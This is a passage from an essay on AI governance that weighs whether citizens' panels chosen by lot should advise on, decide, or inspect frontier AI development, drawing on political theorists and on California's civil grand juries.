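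Voters can hold officials to account most easily when the results of a decision arrive before the next election, which makes frontier AI a hard case. A reckless release that happens to cause no disaster looks the same to voters as a careful one, while a slowdown that prevented a disaster would look like needless delay. If the damage were as great as some company leaders fear, voting officials out afterwards would do little good. Landa and Pevnick also concede that a single vote is a coarse way to judge an official on many issues, and AI is only one of them. An American president in a second term cannot run again. These problems weaken the case for relying on elections, but they do not show that a panel would do better, since its members would never face a vote.

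### Advice with some weight

Landa and Pevnick want lot-drawn bodies to supply information. Their main example is the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of people learn about an issue, discuss it and then give their opinions, which have no formal standing. They describe three uses for the results:

- A minority can use them to question the majority's reasoning, if the sample ended up disagreeing with the majority.
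- Officials can learn what people want on subjects where the public has no settled opinion.
- If the sample and the wider public both disagree with government policy, people have grounds to suspect capture and demand an explanation.

The last use suits the American dispute over the pace of AI. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast, but the president has rejected a slowdown. If a lot-drawn panel questioned the companies and their critics and then agreed with the polls, officials would find it harder to dismiss the majority view as uninformed. If the panel disagreed, campaigners for a slowdown would have reason to reconsider their case.

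Landa and Pevnick also see value in Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, where a lot-drawn panel studies a measure already on the ballot and publishes its judgement for voters to use or ignore. They are more wary of British Columbia's assembly on electoral reform, which could decide what question went to a referendum. They think that assembly was a special case because it was hard to predict who would gain from a new voting system. Every AI developer, by contrast, would know at once whether it stood to lose from a limit on training.

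Landa and Pevnick want people to give a panel's conclusions some weight but not to defer to them, because the more weight a panel has, the greater the incentive to capture it. A minister who promised in advance to adopt whatever the panel recommended would give it the kind of power they fear. So might organisers who ran such a good process that everybody trusted it, which is awkward for their position. Landa and Pevnick accept this, and suggest that lingering doubts about recruitment or briefing materials could help to keep citizens sceptical. But organisers cannot set public trust at the right level and keep it there.

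### Blind deference

In her 2020 book *Democracy without Shortcuts*, the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that binding panels require blind deference, meaning that everyone else has to accept their decisions without any control over them. Her objection would hold even if every panel member were honest.

Lafont (2020), in *A militant defence of democracy*, defines blind deference more exactly. People defer blindly when they have no reason to expect the decisions to match those they would have made themselves if they had considered the question with the relevant information. The match has to be in interests, values and aims, not in technical knowledge. People who know nothing about testing AI models can leave the testing to engineers, provided the public has first decided what the engineers should protect and how much risk to accept. Lafont applies the same rule to the experts who set interest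 rates.

She thinks binding panels fail this test because members learn and often change their minds drastically, while the rest of the public does not. Suppose that 65% of the public and 65 of a panel's 100 members start out wanting an AI slowdown. After several weekends of evidence, 25 of those members change their minds, and the panel votes 60 to 40 against it, while public support is still 65%. A binding panel would then impose a decision that most people oppose, for reasons they may never have heard, whereas an advisory panel would have to persuade them.

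If panels decided many questions this way, Lafont expects that law and public opinion would drift apart and that laws would become harder to enforce, because enforcement depends partly on public support. She thinks neither better decisions nor a fair turn for everyone would solve the problem. In *Sticking to the Long Road of Participatory Democracy*, she accepts that a system of rotating panels might keep any group from dominating the others, but thinks people would still feel alienated from its laws if they could not tell whether they could accept the reasons behind them.

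The political theorist Hubertus Buchstein has suggested limiting binding panels to questions where politicians have a conflict of interest, such as the electoral rules they run under. Advocates of an AI panel could use this argument if politicians depended on AI companies for donations. Lafont replies that if the decisions do not need to match what the public wants, a few experts could make them faster and more cheaply. If the decisions do need to match, the public itself has to learn about the issue and form a view.

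The standard may be what the public would want if it were well informed, and a random sample of the public is better evidence of that than a committee of specialists. Lafont has come close to accepting this. In *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024), she and the political theorist Nadia Urbinati write that a panel's reasons are "likely to be those that resonate with the rest of the citizenry" (quoted in Pénigaud de Mourgues, *The Oasis and the Mirage*). If so, people outside the panel have some grounds to expect its reasons to match their own, so their deference is not blind by Lafont's stricter definition. But they still have no control over the decision, and that part of her objection is harder to answer.

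Pénigaud de Mourgues, who observed two French assemblies, reports that members of the climate convention ended up distrusting the general public even more than they distrusted the government, which supports her fear of drift.

### When a panel and a parliament disagree

Many supporters of sortition want panels and parliaments to share power. Kalypso Nicolaidis, for example, has proposed a permanent European assembly chosen by lot to sit alongside the European Parliament. Lafont and Urbinati, in *Why Citizens’ Assemblies should not have Decision-making Power*, ask what would happen when the two disagreed. If the parliament prevails, the assembly is only advisory. If the assembly prevails, a few randomly chosen people overrule the representatives of the majority, and the system becomes a lottocracy. They conclude that sharing power risks giving Europe "the worst of both worlds".

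Several familiar rules for settling conflicts fit neither description. If a panel votes to stop a company from starting a very large training run and the parliament votes to allow it, the company has to wait until the rule has settled the matter.

| Rule | 55% of parliament votes to go ahead | 70% of parliament votes to go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Panel only advises | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Panel can delay for six months | Goes ahead after six months | Goes ahead after six months |
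| Two-thirds of parliament can override | Stopped | Goes ahead |
| Disagreement triggers a referendum | Voters decide | Voters decide |
| Panel has a veto | Stopped | Stopped |

A panel with the power of delay can make a company wait, but parliament still makes the final decision. Britain's House of Lords has a similar power and can usually delay a bill for about a year but not block it. In a race between AI companies, a six-month delay might be most of what the two sides are arguing about.

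Under the two-thirds rule, neither body always wins. Lafont and Urbinati's complaint applies in full when between a half and two-thirds of parliament opposes the panel, because the panel then defeats an elected majority. An American president can also block a majority in Congress with a veto, but voters elect the president.

A referendum avoids both halves of the dilemma by letting the public make the final decision. But it is slow and expensive, so a country could use it to settle a general rule but not to approve each new model. The United States has never held a national referendum.

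The dilemma therefore holds only if the same body has to win every conflict. Lafont and Urbinati are still right that a proposal is incomplete until it specifies who wins, and they point out that Nicolaidis did not specify this. A proposal also has to set out what happens before the conflict is settled. If the company could start training while the parliament debated, the panel's objection would have no effect until the parliament voted.

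Landa and Pevnick's more practical objection to limited powers is that others can work around them. John McCormick, a political theorist, would let a lot-drawn body veto one act of Congress, one executive order and one Supreme Court decision in its one-year term. Congress could respond by splitting its programme into many small bills. AI developers could similarly divide a large advance into ten modest releases, so that a single veto stopped only one. A power to delay every training run above a certain size would be harder to evade, but it would also make the panel more powerful and so a better target for capture.

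Vandamme (2024), in *Democracy without elections and the value of political parties*, extends the referendum to answer the complaint that people outside a panel have no formal way to challenge it. If enough citizens signed a petition, they could force a vote on whether to cancel a lot-drawn body's decision or dissolve the body. Vandamme prefers dissolving the body to recalling individual members, because recall would be harsh on people who never asked for the job.

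These rights would give outsiders real control, in some ways more than elections do, because outsiders would not have to wait for a fixed date. Vandamme admits that the rights would favour people with the time, confidence and organisation to run a petition. In AI, those people might well work for the companies, since a developer facing a costly delay could pay for a signature campaign more easily than most groups that wanted the delay.

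### Reviewing a proposed limit on training

Lafont and Urbinati also object to panels that merely advise officials. They think the public has ignored many citizens' assemblies because it had no part in them. They propose that civil society groups suggest measures, lot-drawn panels review and improve them, and parliaments or, in many cases, voters decide.

Imagine a country that allows referendums, and a proposal that no company may train a model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations until an independent tester has passed its previous model. The process might go as follows:

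1. A campaign group drafts the proposal and collects a fairly low number of signatures, say 50,000.
2. A lottery selects a panel of 100 people, who question developers, chip specialists, safety researchers, and doctors who hope that better models will speed up their work.
3. The panel improves the text. One witness points out that a company could split a large run into two smaller ones, so members rewrite the limit to count them together. Another warns that better training methods will make the figure too high, so they let a regulator lower it within a fixed range.
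4. The panel ranks the proposal by urgency against others it has reviewed, and publishes the main arguments for and against.
5. The parliament has to debate the new text and vote on it, or the government puts it to a referendum.

Pénigaud de Mourgues writes that Lafont and Urbinati favour the referendum in their book because they think it is not enough for citizens to put an item on someone else's agenda.

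Nobody has to accept the panel's opinion under this model, but the panel still has considerable power in the third step, where it could weaken the limit until the campaigners no longer wanted it. Pénigaud de Mourgues calls the model lottocratic for this reason. Landa and Pevnick's worry about British Columbia also applies, since a developer would gain a great deal by persuading members to raise the limit. Letting the campaigners keep their original text on the ballot beside the panel's version would reduce that risk. Switzerland does something similar when its parliament drafts an alternative to a popular initiative.

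The model also depends on members being able to explain themselves to the public. Pénigaud de Mourgues found that French members often struggled to say why they had changed their minds, and sometimes forgot their reasons. He thinks a different design could encourage them to develop reasons that would persuade outsiders, but that the public might still listen to the more polished arguments of political parties.

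Speed is a harder problem. If the signatures and the panel took three months each, and the referendum campaign six, the limit would come a year after the campaigners proposed it. That may be acceptable for a rule meant to last several years, but it is too slow for deciding whether a company can release a particular model next month. An agency would have to make those decisions under the rule.

In the United States, the process could end in a vote in Congress but not a national referendum. Some states, including California, allow citizens to put laws on the ballot. But a company could move its training to another state, and the bill senators were negotiating in September would have overridden state AI laws.

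### Relying on existing institutions

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that AI needs new forms of participation. *Against “Democratizing AI”* (Himmelreich, 2022) responds to calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He argues that these calls do not answer a real demand for legitimacy, and that the new participation would duplicate existing institutions. In his view, it would also use a lot of resources, which leads to injustices of its own, and it would be morally short-sighted and create new problems. He also considers it the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate it. He would prefer to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

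*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* also favours indirect democratic oversight, on the grounds that wider participation could be too costly and would put a heavy burden on citizens. But it adds that AI might make it easier for people to deliberate and decide together.

The objection that participation demands too much of citizens is weaker against a lot-drawn panel than against mass participation, because a panel requires a lot of effort from 100 people and almost none from everyone else. Lafont dislikes panels for exactly that reason, so advocates of panels can answer one of these critics only by conceding something to the other.

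The objection about duplication depends on what existing institutions do. A panel on testing or disclosure might add little to existing American rules, but none of those rules covers the pace of development, so a panel on pace would not duplicate them. Himmelreich's argument would still support asking Congress to fill that gap, and publishing the White House's testing framework so that legislators and voters could judge how officials use it.

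Lafont adds that panels cannot do the work of political parties. Parties have the staff, continuity and motive to turn expert knowledge into a programme that voters can understand and choose. A panel that met for a few weekends might propose a sensible limit on training, but it could not fit that limit into a wider plan for energy, defence and jobs. Lafont admits that parties are in crisis and may not be able to do this work for much longer.

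In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) warn against dismissing democratic control of AI too quickly. They identify eight sceptical arguments they find initially plausible but mistaken, though they accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks.

### Replies from defenders of binding panels

The philosopher William Talbott argues that Lafont is comparing panels with an elected government that Americans do not have. In *How Dysfunctional Must Real-World Democracies Become*, he notes that senators representing 16.2% of the population control half the votes in the Senate. He also describes a tax rule that lets private equity and hedge fund managers pay 20% on much of their income instead of 37%. Few voters have heard of the rule, and it survives each time Congress revises the tax code. Talbott expects a panel would vote almost unanimously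 to end it.

Talbott concludes that the public has to defer to someone on questions like this. It cannot study them all, so it must rely either on legislators who make deals in private or on a representative group that has heard every side. Frontier AI raises questions of the same kind. For example, the government now uses a classified process to decide which models it should vet.

Landa and Pevnick deliberately compare well-designed elections with well-designed lotteries, while Talbott compares Congress as it is with a panel as he imagines it. Neither comparison settles what a real government should do, because a real panel would have faults too. Pénigaud de Mourgues points out that nobody knows how members would behave once they had binding power, or whether lobbyists could influence them more easily than they influence politicians. Lafont similarly notes that the favourable evidence from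 past panels comes mostly from panels that only advised.

Talbott also notes that Lafont accepts courts that can strike down laws, although their judges are few and unelected. She defends them because anyone can bring a case, which lets a minority force the majority to justify itself. A panel could offer some of the same protections by publishing its reasons and hearing petitions. But courts are supposed to apply rights already in a constitution, while a panel that set the pace of AI would be choosing a new policy.

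Agencies may be the closer comparison. They make binding decisions every day that few people pay attention to, but they act under laws that a legislature can change, and courts can check whether they have complied. A panel under the same controls would require no more deference than an agency does. The objection is much stronger against a panel that no legislature could overrule or abolish.

Talbott would introduce binding panels gradually, so that people could base their trust on the results. He recognises that the United States would first have to amend its constitution. Panels would begin with measures that at least two-thirds of the public supports but Congress has failed to pass, and with important questions on which most people have no opinion. He expects people to watch the sessions on television and follow the members most like themselves, and so learn along with the panel.

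An AI slowdown would barely qualify for the first group, since only two of the five polls Hendrix compared put concern about the pace of AI above two-thirds. Talbott also assumes that no panel would overrule such a large majority. But if members change their minds as often as Lafont says, a panel might make a binding decision against that majority.

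## The case for lot-drawn panels that inspect and report

A panel that only checks whether an AI company has kept its promises does not decide how fast AI should be developed, so it cannot overrule the public on that question. The political theorist Samuel Bagg, in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, argues that lotteries are best suited to this kind of checking. He doubts that people chosen by lot can speak for the public, and thinks a legislature chosen by lot would depend too heavily on whoever trained it. But he thinks such people are unusually hard to capture, so he would have them watch officials who are easier to capture.

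### Why a lottery resists capture

Bagg describes three ways in which private interests capture officials. They can influence who gets the post, by lobbying whoever makes the appointment or helping a candidate win election. They can influence sitting officials, often through the prospect of a lucrative job in the industry. They can also benefit, without doing anything, from blind spots that career officials share, such as too much deference to experts who are wrong. A lottery stops anyone from choosing the members. Bagg thinks it also weakens the other two forms of capture, because people who serve briefly have no political career to protect and do not belong to the political class.

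The drawback is that a lottery is as likely to pass over the best candidate as it is to pass over a friend of the company. Bagg takes this point from Peter Stone, another political theorist, who recommends lotteries where keeping out bad reasons for a choice matters more than letting in good ones. Bagg thinks that is often true of oversight. He adds that lotteries historically served mainly to keep factions from taking over public office, and that most drew from small pools that did not resemble the population.

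This defence depends much less on representation than Landemore's or Guerrero's. A jury can be far too small to represent the public and still be almost impossible to pack. If twelve jurors are drawn at random from all adults, a group that makes up a tenth of the population has a 28% chance of having nobody on the jury. But if 5% of adults have some tie to an AI company, the chance that seven or more of the twelve jurors have one is about one in two million.

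The draw has to be random. If members volunteer, a company can encourage its friends to come forward, so Bagg would make service compulsory for anyone selected. The panel also needs some variety, since twelve retired executives might share the blind spots of the officials they were watching.

The task also has to be narrow. Bagg's "citizen oversight juries" would sit for a few days or weeks and answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether officials who approved a merger had favoured a private interest over a defined public one. Advocates would argue each side, and the challengers would have to meet a set burden of proof. An outside group could start a case by appealing, or the law could require a case for every decision above a certain size. Because members would learn mostly from the rival advocates, organisers would have less room to steer them.

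Bagg would let some of these juries overturn decisions and others only trigger a review by judges, experts or legislators. A panel that just reports has less power than any he proposes, but his reasons for trusting its members still apply.

### A public trial for a scientific dispute

Bagg's juries would judge officials, while the political scientist Zeynep Pamuk would have citizens judge a dispute between experts. She wants to revive the science court, which the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed in the 1960s and 1970s. Her post about her book, *Zeynep Pamuk's "Politics and Expertise"* (2022), describes the original design, in which scientists with rival positions would cross-examine one another in front of a panel of scientist judges.

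In 1976 Minnesota tried using a science court to review a plan to run a transmission line across farmland, according to Oxford Political Review's *Zeynep Pamuk on Politics and Expertise* (2024). The court was supposed to settle only the facts, but the farmers rejected it as a ploy to give power to unelected experts.

Pamuk keeps the cross-examination but replaces the scientist judges with a citizen jury, which considers facts and values together. Suppose the dispute is whether a new AI model would help an amateur make a dangerous virus. One team of scientists presents tests in which the model gave little help. A second team argues that the tests were too short and the volunteers poorly motivated. Each side questions the other in public. The jurors then weigh the evidence, discuss whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and recommend a policy. Scientist judges confined to the facts could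 only estimate the risk at, say, one in a thousand, and someone else would have to decide whether that was too high.

The recommendation goes to politicians or an agency. *Judging the Science*, a review of Pamuk's proposal in *Issues in Science and Technology*, notes that legislators could ignore the recommendation. The reviewer sees more promise in the debate itself, which would let people watch scientists disagree instead of just being told to trust them.

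A science court works only if both sides have the evidence. In a dispute about an unreleased model, the company has most of it, so an outsider first needs a legal right to inspect it.

### California's civil grand juries

Panels of residents already have that right over local government in California. Every county has a civil grand jury, which spends a year investigating public bodies of its own choosing. According to *A Practical Guide to Supervising Civil Grand Juries* (Jahr, 2020), most have 19 members, though Los Angeles has 23 and the smallest counties can have 11.

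The courts draw lots only at the last stage of choosing a jury. About three-quarters of them recruit volunteers. Judges or their staff screen and interview the volunteers, and in most counties the court assembles a pool of 25 to 30. If more people attend than the jury needs, an official puts their names on folded ballots and draws the jury from a box, under section 908 of the California Penal Code. Someone who reaches a pool of 30 has a 63% chance of getting one of the 19 seats, so the screening matters much more than the draw. It also produces unusually old juries. In Los Angeles, 221 of the 230 jurors who served over ten years were older than 55, according to *California's Civil Grand Juries and Prison Conditions 2007–2017* (Adeleye, Oakes and Killingley, 2020). The work can take four or five days a week, and Jahr gives the standard pay as $15 a day.

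Jurors swear not to disclose the evidence, what any juror said or how anyone voted. Deliberately breaking this oath is a misdemeanour. In return, the jury can examine almost any public record in the county without a formal records request. Exceptions include medical files and lawyers' confidential advice. The jury can also obtain subpoenas, though Jahr says it rarely needs them because most witnesses cooperate.

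A report needs the votes of 12 of the 19 jurors, and documents must support its findings. The jury normally has to meet the body it is investigating, and it sends that body the relevant pages two working days before publication so that officials can point out errors. A judge can block a report that exceeds the jury's legal powers but cannot edit one for reaching the wrong conclusion.

The law then requires elected county officers and heads of agencies to respond within 60 days, and governing bodies such as city councils within 90. They must say whether they agree with each finding. For each recommendation, they must say whether they have carried it out, will do so by a stated time, need to study it further or reject it, and explain why.

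### What happens after the answers

Officials usually answer the recommendations of civil grand juries. The San Francisco Civil Grand Jury's *Continuity Report* (2021) checked 168 responses to three years of recommendations and found that 18 broke the rules, all by leaving out a date. The Marin County Civil Grand Jury (2023) found that 54% of responses to the previous year's recommendations reported action taken or planned, 32% promised further study, and 14% were refusals.

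A promise to act is weaker evidence than action. In San Francisco, 23 of the 93 recommendations were still waiting for action or study, and the other 70 included some that officials had refused. Of the 14 recommendations from the most recent year, officials had carried out one, promised seven and rejected six. Some promises also lapsed. The police department twice said it would renew an agreement with the health department on handling mental health crises, then said in 2020 that it would not. These figures also don't show how many changes the juries caused, because officials can report changes they would have made anyway.

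Adeleye and colleagues used a harder test, comparing 150 annual reports from 15 counties with 25 lawsuits over jail conditions to see whether juries had noticed the problems beforehand. Some juries were stern critics, while others were "naïve cheerleaders for failing facilities". Few showed any sign of knowing about lawsuits against the jails they were visiting. Mendocino County, where a prisoner died in 2014, had no reports of jail inspections in the last four years of the study. Thoroughness varied even within a county. Los Angeles juries made 138 inspections in one year and 56 in another.

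Adeleye and colleagues conclude that the juries are a useful addition to professional inspection but cannot replace it. Their evidence is more about skill and persistence than about capture, since an honest jury may still miss an overcrowded cell.

### Inspecting a frontier developer

Civil grand juries cannot investigate private businesses, so a panel with similar powers over AI companies would need a new law. Suppose a legislature created one, with 19 members drawn at random and required to serve for a month. It could give them questions like these:

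| Question | What members would examine | What they could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company finish the tests it had promised before releasing a model? | Its published safety framework, test records and the release decision | A yes or no for each promised test |
| Did outside evaluators get the access the company had promised them? | Contracts, access records and the evaluators' complaints | What the company refused, and its reason |
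| Did the company have a good reason to remove evidence from an evaluator's report? | The full report and the edited one | Which cuts protected a real secret |
| Did managers release a model against the advice of safety staff? | Internal messages and private interviews | That it happened, and the managers' reasons, without names |

The third question arose in practice this October, with METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic. Nineteen people with no stake in the company could have read both the redacted and unredacted versions and heard each side's argument about every redaction.

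Evaluators, rather than panel members, would test the models and explain the results. A second team could try to find faults in those results, as in Pamuk's court. Members could then ask what the evaluators had been unable to check, who paid them, and whether their results supported their conclusions.

Members could answer most of these questions without seeing a model's code or its weights, the numbers that training produces. They could read documents in a secure room and take no copies. If a file explained how to make a weapon, the evaluators could describe it to members instead of showing it. An oath like California's would cover everything else. The company could see a draft and ask for cuts, but a judge would decide which to make.

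Security clearance is harder to arrange. A panel that reviewed the US government's classified process for choosing which models to vet would need cleared members. But if officials can refuse clearance, they can influence who serves, which weakens the protection the lottery provides. The law could limit the grounds for refusal and require officials to publish how many people they turned away.

The 60- and 90-day deadlines would also need to be shorter. A company could release a model and start work on its successor before it had to explain why it skipped a test.

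### Dependence, pressure and the lack of a sanction

Members of such a panel would depend on the people who explained the evidence to them. Bagg makes the same objection to lot-drawn legislatures, and for juries he proposes a narrow question and openly partisan advocates. That works well when a rival company appeals against a merger, because the rival knows the industry and wants to win. When the question is what happened inside an AI laboratory, there may be no informed opponent. The law would have to create one, for example by giving a second evaluation group full access and its own budget. California's grand juries illustrate the risk of not doing so. Most cannot afford experts, and their usual lawyer also represents the county departments they investigate. Adeleye and colleagues suspect that jailers pointed out some of the defects the juries reported, perhaps to strengthen their case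 for new buildings.

A narrow question also gives power to whoever writes it. If a panel checks a company against the company's own safety framework, a company that promises very little will pass. Bagg accepts that a legislature might design a biased jury, but says any form of oversight carries the same risk. That is fair, though a panel can still only be as demanding as the standard it applies. Laws that require companies to publish frameworks, such as California's, give a panel something to check but do not ensure that the frameworks promise much.

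Companies might also try to bribe or pressure members. Bagg replies that cash and threats are easier to police than the prospect of a job, and that courts already protect jurors with anonymity, media blackouts and monitoring after the trial. This only partly answers Landa and Pevnick's worry about later jobs, so members would still need to be banned from working for the company for several years after they serve. The short term would help, since a company would have only a month to identify the members and win them over. Members may also fear being sued. California lets people sue grand jurors for defamation but makes the county pay for the jurors' defence, and members of an AI panel would need their defence paid for too.

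The voting rule also affects how easily a company could suppress a report. When a report needs 12 votes out of 19, the company has to win over only eight members to block it. California makes this worse by not authorising minority reports. If, for example, any five members could publish a dissent, the company would have to win over 15 of the 19 to block both the report and a dissent. The evaluators would also have seen the evidence, and a law could allow them to tell the regulator if the panel left out something important.

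The last objection is that inspection changes little if nobody can punish the company. Adeleye and colleagues say the juries' greatest weakness is that they "can only warn and advise". One reply is that others can act on what a panel finds. A regulator could fine a company for a broken promise, and a government department could stop buying its models. A rival that had agreed to slow down would learn whether the company had done so too, which is what Landemore and Tang want a trusted witness to establish. But all of these responses depend on somebody choosing to act, and the record in San Francisco suggests that officials often postpone or refuse.

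The law could instead require the regulator to respond to a panel's finding. For example, if 12 members concluded that a company had skipped a promised test, the regulator might have to open an investigation within two weeks and publish the result. This resembles the weaker version of Bagg's juries, which trigger a review instead of overturning a decision. The panel would still not decide whether the model stayed on sale.

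Bagg worries most about letting panels block decisions as well as inspect and report. Every additional body that can block a decision makes change harder, and he fears this could protect the status quo against useful reforms. In AI, the effect would depend on what the panel could block. A panel that could stop releases would slow companies down, but one that could overturn a regulator's orders would give companies another chance to escape them.

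## Whether people chosen by lot can be authorised to act for everyone

A panel that can stop a release or limit training decides for millions of people who did not pick its members. Critics ask what authorises it to do so, where authorisation is the act by which people give someone the right to decide on their behalf. A panel needs that right before it makes any decision, even if it answers for every decision afterwards.

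### What authorisation does

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin took the idea from Thomas Hobbes, who thought that a representative is someone others have given the right to act for them. In Hobbes's account, as Pitkin (1964) describes it, the representative uses that right freely, and the people represented are bound by the result and responsible for it. An owner who authorises an agent to sell a house has to honour the sale, even if the price was too low. A neighbour with the same income and tastes as the owner, who would have made the same deal, can't sell the house without the owner's authorisation.

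Pitkin thought this definition incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* summarises her fuller scheme, in which the formal side of representation consists of authorisation and accountability, and resemblance between representatives and the public is a separate category. A panel could therefore mirror the population perfectly and still be in the neighbour's position.

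### Why elections replaced the lottery

Harrington, Montesquieu and Rousseau all associated lotteries with democracy and elections with aristocracy. Yet within a generation of Rousseau's *Social Contract* (1762), American and French revolutionaries had declared citizens equal and given lotteries almost no thought. At the US Constitutional Convention, James Wilson suggested that electors drawn by lot from Congress should choose the president, but the delegates set the idea aside almost immediately.

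Manin (1997), in *The Principles of Representative Government*, doubts that the size of modern states explains why they chose election over lot. England and Wales had only about 280,000 voters in 1754, and officials could have drawn lots in each district and then drawn again among those selected. New England towns were small enough to discuss their affairs in a single meeting, yet they also elected their officers.

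Manin's explanation is that people had come to believe that rightful authority depends on the consent of those who live under it. In 1647, when Cromwell's army debated England's constitution at Putney, Rainsborough argued that the poorest man in England had no duty to obey a government he had no say in accepting. The Declaration of Independence states the same principle. Voters consent to the power of the person they elect, whereas people drawn by lot, Manin writes, "are not put in power by anyone". Medieval kings and popes had already used elections to obtain consent. They asked communities to send delegates with full powers, and once the delegates had agreed to a tax, the ruler could say that everyone else had consented too and must pay.

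Manin admits that his explanation is partly conjecture, since the founders barely discussed lotteries. Sutherland (2017), in *Election by Lot and the Democratic Diarchy*, suggests several other explanations: Madison wanted elections because he expected them to select wise and virtuous rulers, and rich men had reason to like a method that usually selected them. Sutherland also notes that 85% of British county constituencies had uncontested elections before 1832, so most voters there had no choice.

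If Sutherland is right, the founders may have cared less about consent than Manin thinks. But the objection to binding panels depends on whether consent, or something like it, is needed now, whatever the founders' motives were.

### The objection in four steps

The objection runs as follows:

1. A body may make decisions that bind everyone only if the people have authorised it.
2. People authorise a body by choosing its members.
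3. Nobody chooses the members of a lot-drawn panel.
4. So a lot-drawn panel may not make decisions that bind everyone.

The third step is true by design, because a lottery prevents favouritism by ensuring that nobody chooses the members. Anyone who wants a panel's decisions to be binding therefore has to reject the first or second step.

In *Open Democracy*, Landemore argues that if authorisation means the consent of each individual, elected governments do not have it either. If 60% of adults vote and a president wins with 52% of the votes, about 31% of adults chose the president who governs them all. A prior agreement to accept majority rule would solve this problem only if everybody had made it, and there is no record of people ever doing so. Landemore adds that if agreeing to the rules were enough, people could equally agree to a hereditary monarchy.

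She replaces individual consent with authorisation by a majority, which she treats as a necessary condition of democratic legitimacy. In her terms, a lot-drawn panel can be democratic, because everyone had the same chance of a seat, and still lack the right to issue binding commands. So one of the best-known defenders of such panels accepts that a fair draw is not enough to give them that right. She disagrees with the critics about whether a majority can authorise a panel without choosing who sits on it.

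### When advice needs authorisation too

The first step does not apply to a panel that only advises, because its recommendations bind nobody. Jakobi (2023), in *Lottocracy as Democracy*, points out that if an elected body asks a panel for recommendations and then decides whether to adopt them, the decision needs no justification beyond the elected body's own legitimacy. This is still true if the elected body has a duty to respond to the recommendations.

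A president who promises to adopt whatever the panel recommends gives up the judgement that voters elected him or her to exercise. The president can reasonably say that voters approved this only if the promise was part of the election campaign. A promise to put the recommendations to a vote in the legislature avoids the problem, because legislators can still reject them.

A default rule can have a similar effect. Suppose a panel's recommended limit on training becomes law unless the legislature rejects it within 60 days. Legislators could reject it, so they have some responsibility for the result. But if they are in recess, or the majority leader never schedules a vote, the limit takes effect without any elected person having considered it.

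Panels that inspect companies also need authorisation for part of their work. Even if a panel only advises on whether a company should release a model, an order to hand over internal documents binds the company. A statute can grant this power fairly easily, as California's does for its grand juries, because it can specify which records the panel may see and let a judge settle disputes.

### Three ways to authorise a panel

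A legislature could create the panel by statute, or the public could approve it in a constitutional amendment. Voters elect the legislators who define the panel's task, and a lottery fills the seats. The right to decide passes from voters to the panel through the law. *The Paradox of Democratic Selection* (Malkopoulou, 2015) describes the constitutional version as indirect authorisation, in which the constitution represents the people's prior agreement.

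John Locke would have objected to an ordinary statute that gave a panel the power to make rules. In the *Second Treatise*, he argued that the people give a legislature power only "to make laws, and not to make legislators", so it cannot hand its lawmaking to anyone else. Few governments follow Locke strictly, since modern legislatures routinely let agencies write rules, but his objection still has some force against a panel that could make any rule it liked about AI. A constitutional amendment that voters had approved directly would answer it better, because the power would then come from the people themselves.

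A second route is to put the panel's conclusion to a referendum. This authorises the decision, so nobody has to ask who authorised the members. But the voters then make the binding decision, and the panel only proposes it. The panel keeps considerable influence over the voters' options, and that influence would need its own basis in law.

The third possibility is that people authorise the panel by accepting the lottery. Jakobi suggests that a lottery might itself count as a formal authorisation, as an election does. But something besides fairness has to make it one, because a university could run a draw as fair as one held under an act of parliament without giving the people selected any power over others.

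Sutherland tries to fill the gap with "consent by proxy", which he develops from the political scientist James Fishkin. He argues that a large enough sample will include people like me in proportion to our numbers, and that after hearing good evidence they will judge as I would have. The panel's majority therefore gives the answer the whole public would have given, and I can be treated as having agreed to it, just as I am treated as having agreed to the result of an election my candidate lost.

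Sutherland's test of whether a panel can act for everyone is that its decision should not depend on which people the lottery picks. Suppose that 55% of the public would support a limit on training if they all heard the evidence. A randomly drawn panel of 100 would fail to produce a majority for the limit about 18% of the time, and two such panels would reach different results about 30% of the time. With 500 members each, they would differ about 3% of the time. Sutherland would therefore use large panels and, if necessary, drop the small-group discussions so that members don't influence one another. Organisers of citizens' assemblies, however, think these discussions are much of what makes assemblies work.

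Even a perfectly accurate panel would show only what people would have agreed to, and the neighbour who would have sold the house at the right price has still not agreed to sell it. Sutherland accepts that the consent is at best tacit or hypothetical, but replies that the consent in elections is no better. This seems to overlook a difference. Although most voters do not get everything they want from an election, each has had the chance to do something that counts towards the result.

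Landemore considers whether actual, rather than hypothetical, public acceptance could amount to tacit authorisation. For a time, polls found that up to 75% of French people supported the Yellow Vests, protesters whom nobody had elected. She thinks such cases are rare, because silence can also mean that people disapprove or have never heard of the body that claims to act for them.

An episode at France's climate convention supports her caution. Organisers had drawn its 150 members by lot and divided them at random into five groups, and nobody objected. They then created a sixth group, drawn from volunteers in the other five, to work on questions that affected everyone, such as finance. Some members protested that they had never authorised it. The organisers answered that the new group had no power to decide anything, but the critics were not satisfied, and the group was dissolved by the end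 of the weekend. No one took a vote, so it is impossible to know whether most members minded. Landemore concludes that explicit authorisation is more reliable and that organisers should seek it wherever they can.

### Approving an institution and approving its decisions

Critics can still object that a vote to create a panel is not approval of its members or their decisions. Manin made this point before most of the current proposals existed. He wrote that people can agree to have their leaders drawn by lot, but they then consent only to the procedure, whereas under elections they also consent, repeatedly, to the people it puts in office.

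Rousseau saw an advantage in lotteries because citizens vote only once, to pass a general law, and the officials are then picked by chance. If citizens choose each official by name, friendships and grudges affect the choice, and may even affect the election law they write beforehand. But Rousseau wanted lotteries for officials who carried out the laws, and left lawmaking to the citizens. His argument therefore supports a panel that applies a rule about AI, but gives little support to one that writes the rule.

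Voters do not approve individual decisions in elections either. Someone who voted for a senator in 2024 did not approve how that senator would vote on a model released in 2026, which nobody had yet built. The two systems differ in whether people approve the members, and in how often they can withdraw their approval. A referendum in 2027 that created a permanent panel would bind people who were children at the time, and they would never get a comparable vote.

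A time limit would solve much of this. The law could end the panel's powers after four years unless the legislature, or the voters, renewed them. Whoever made that decision would know what earlier panels had done, so they would be approving a record as well as a procedure. They would still have no say over who served next. Whether that matters depends on how much discretion the members have, and other unelected bodies are a useful comparison.

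### Juries, judges and central bankers

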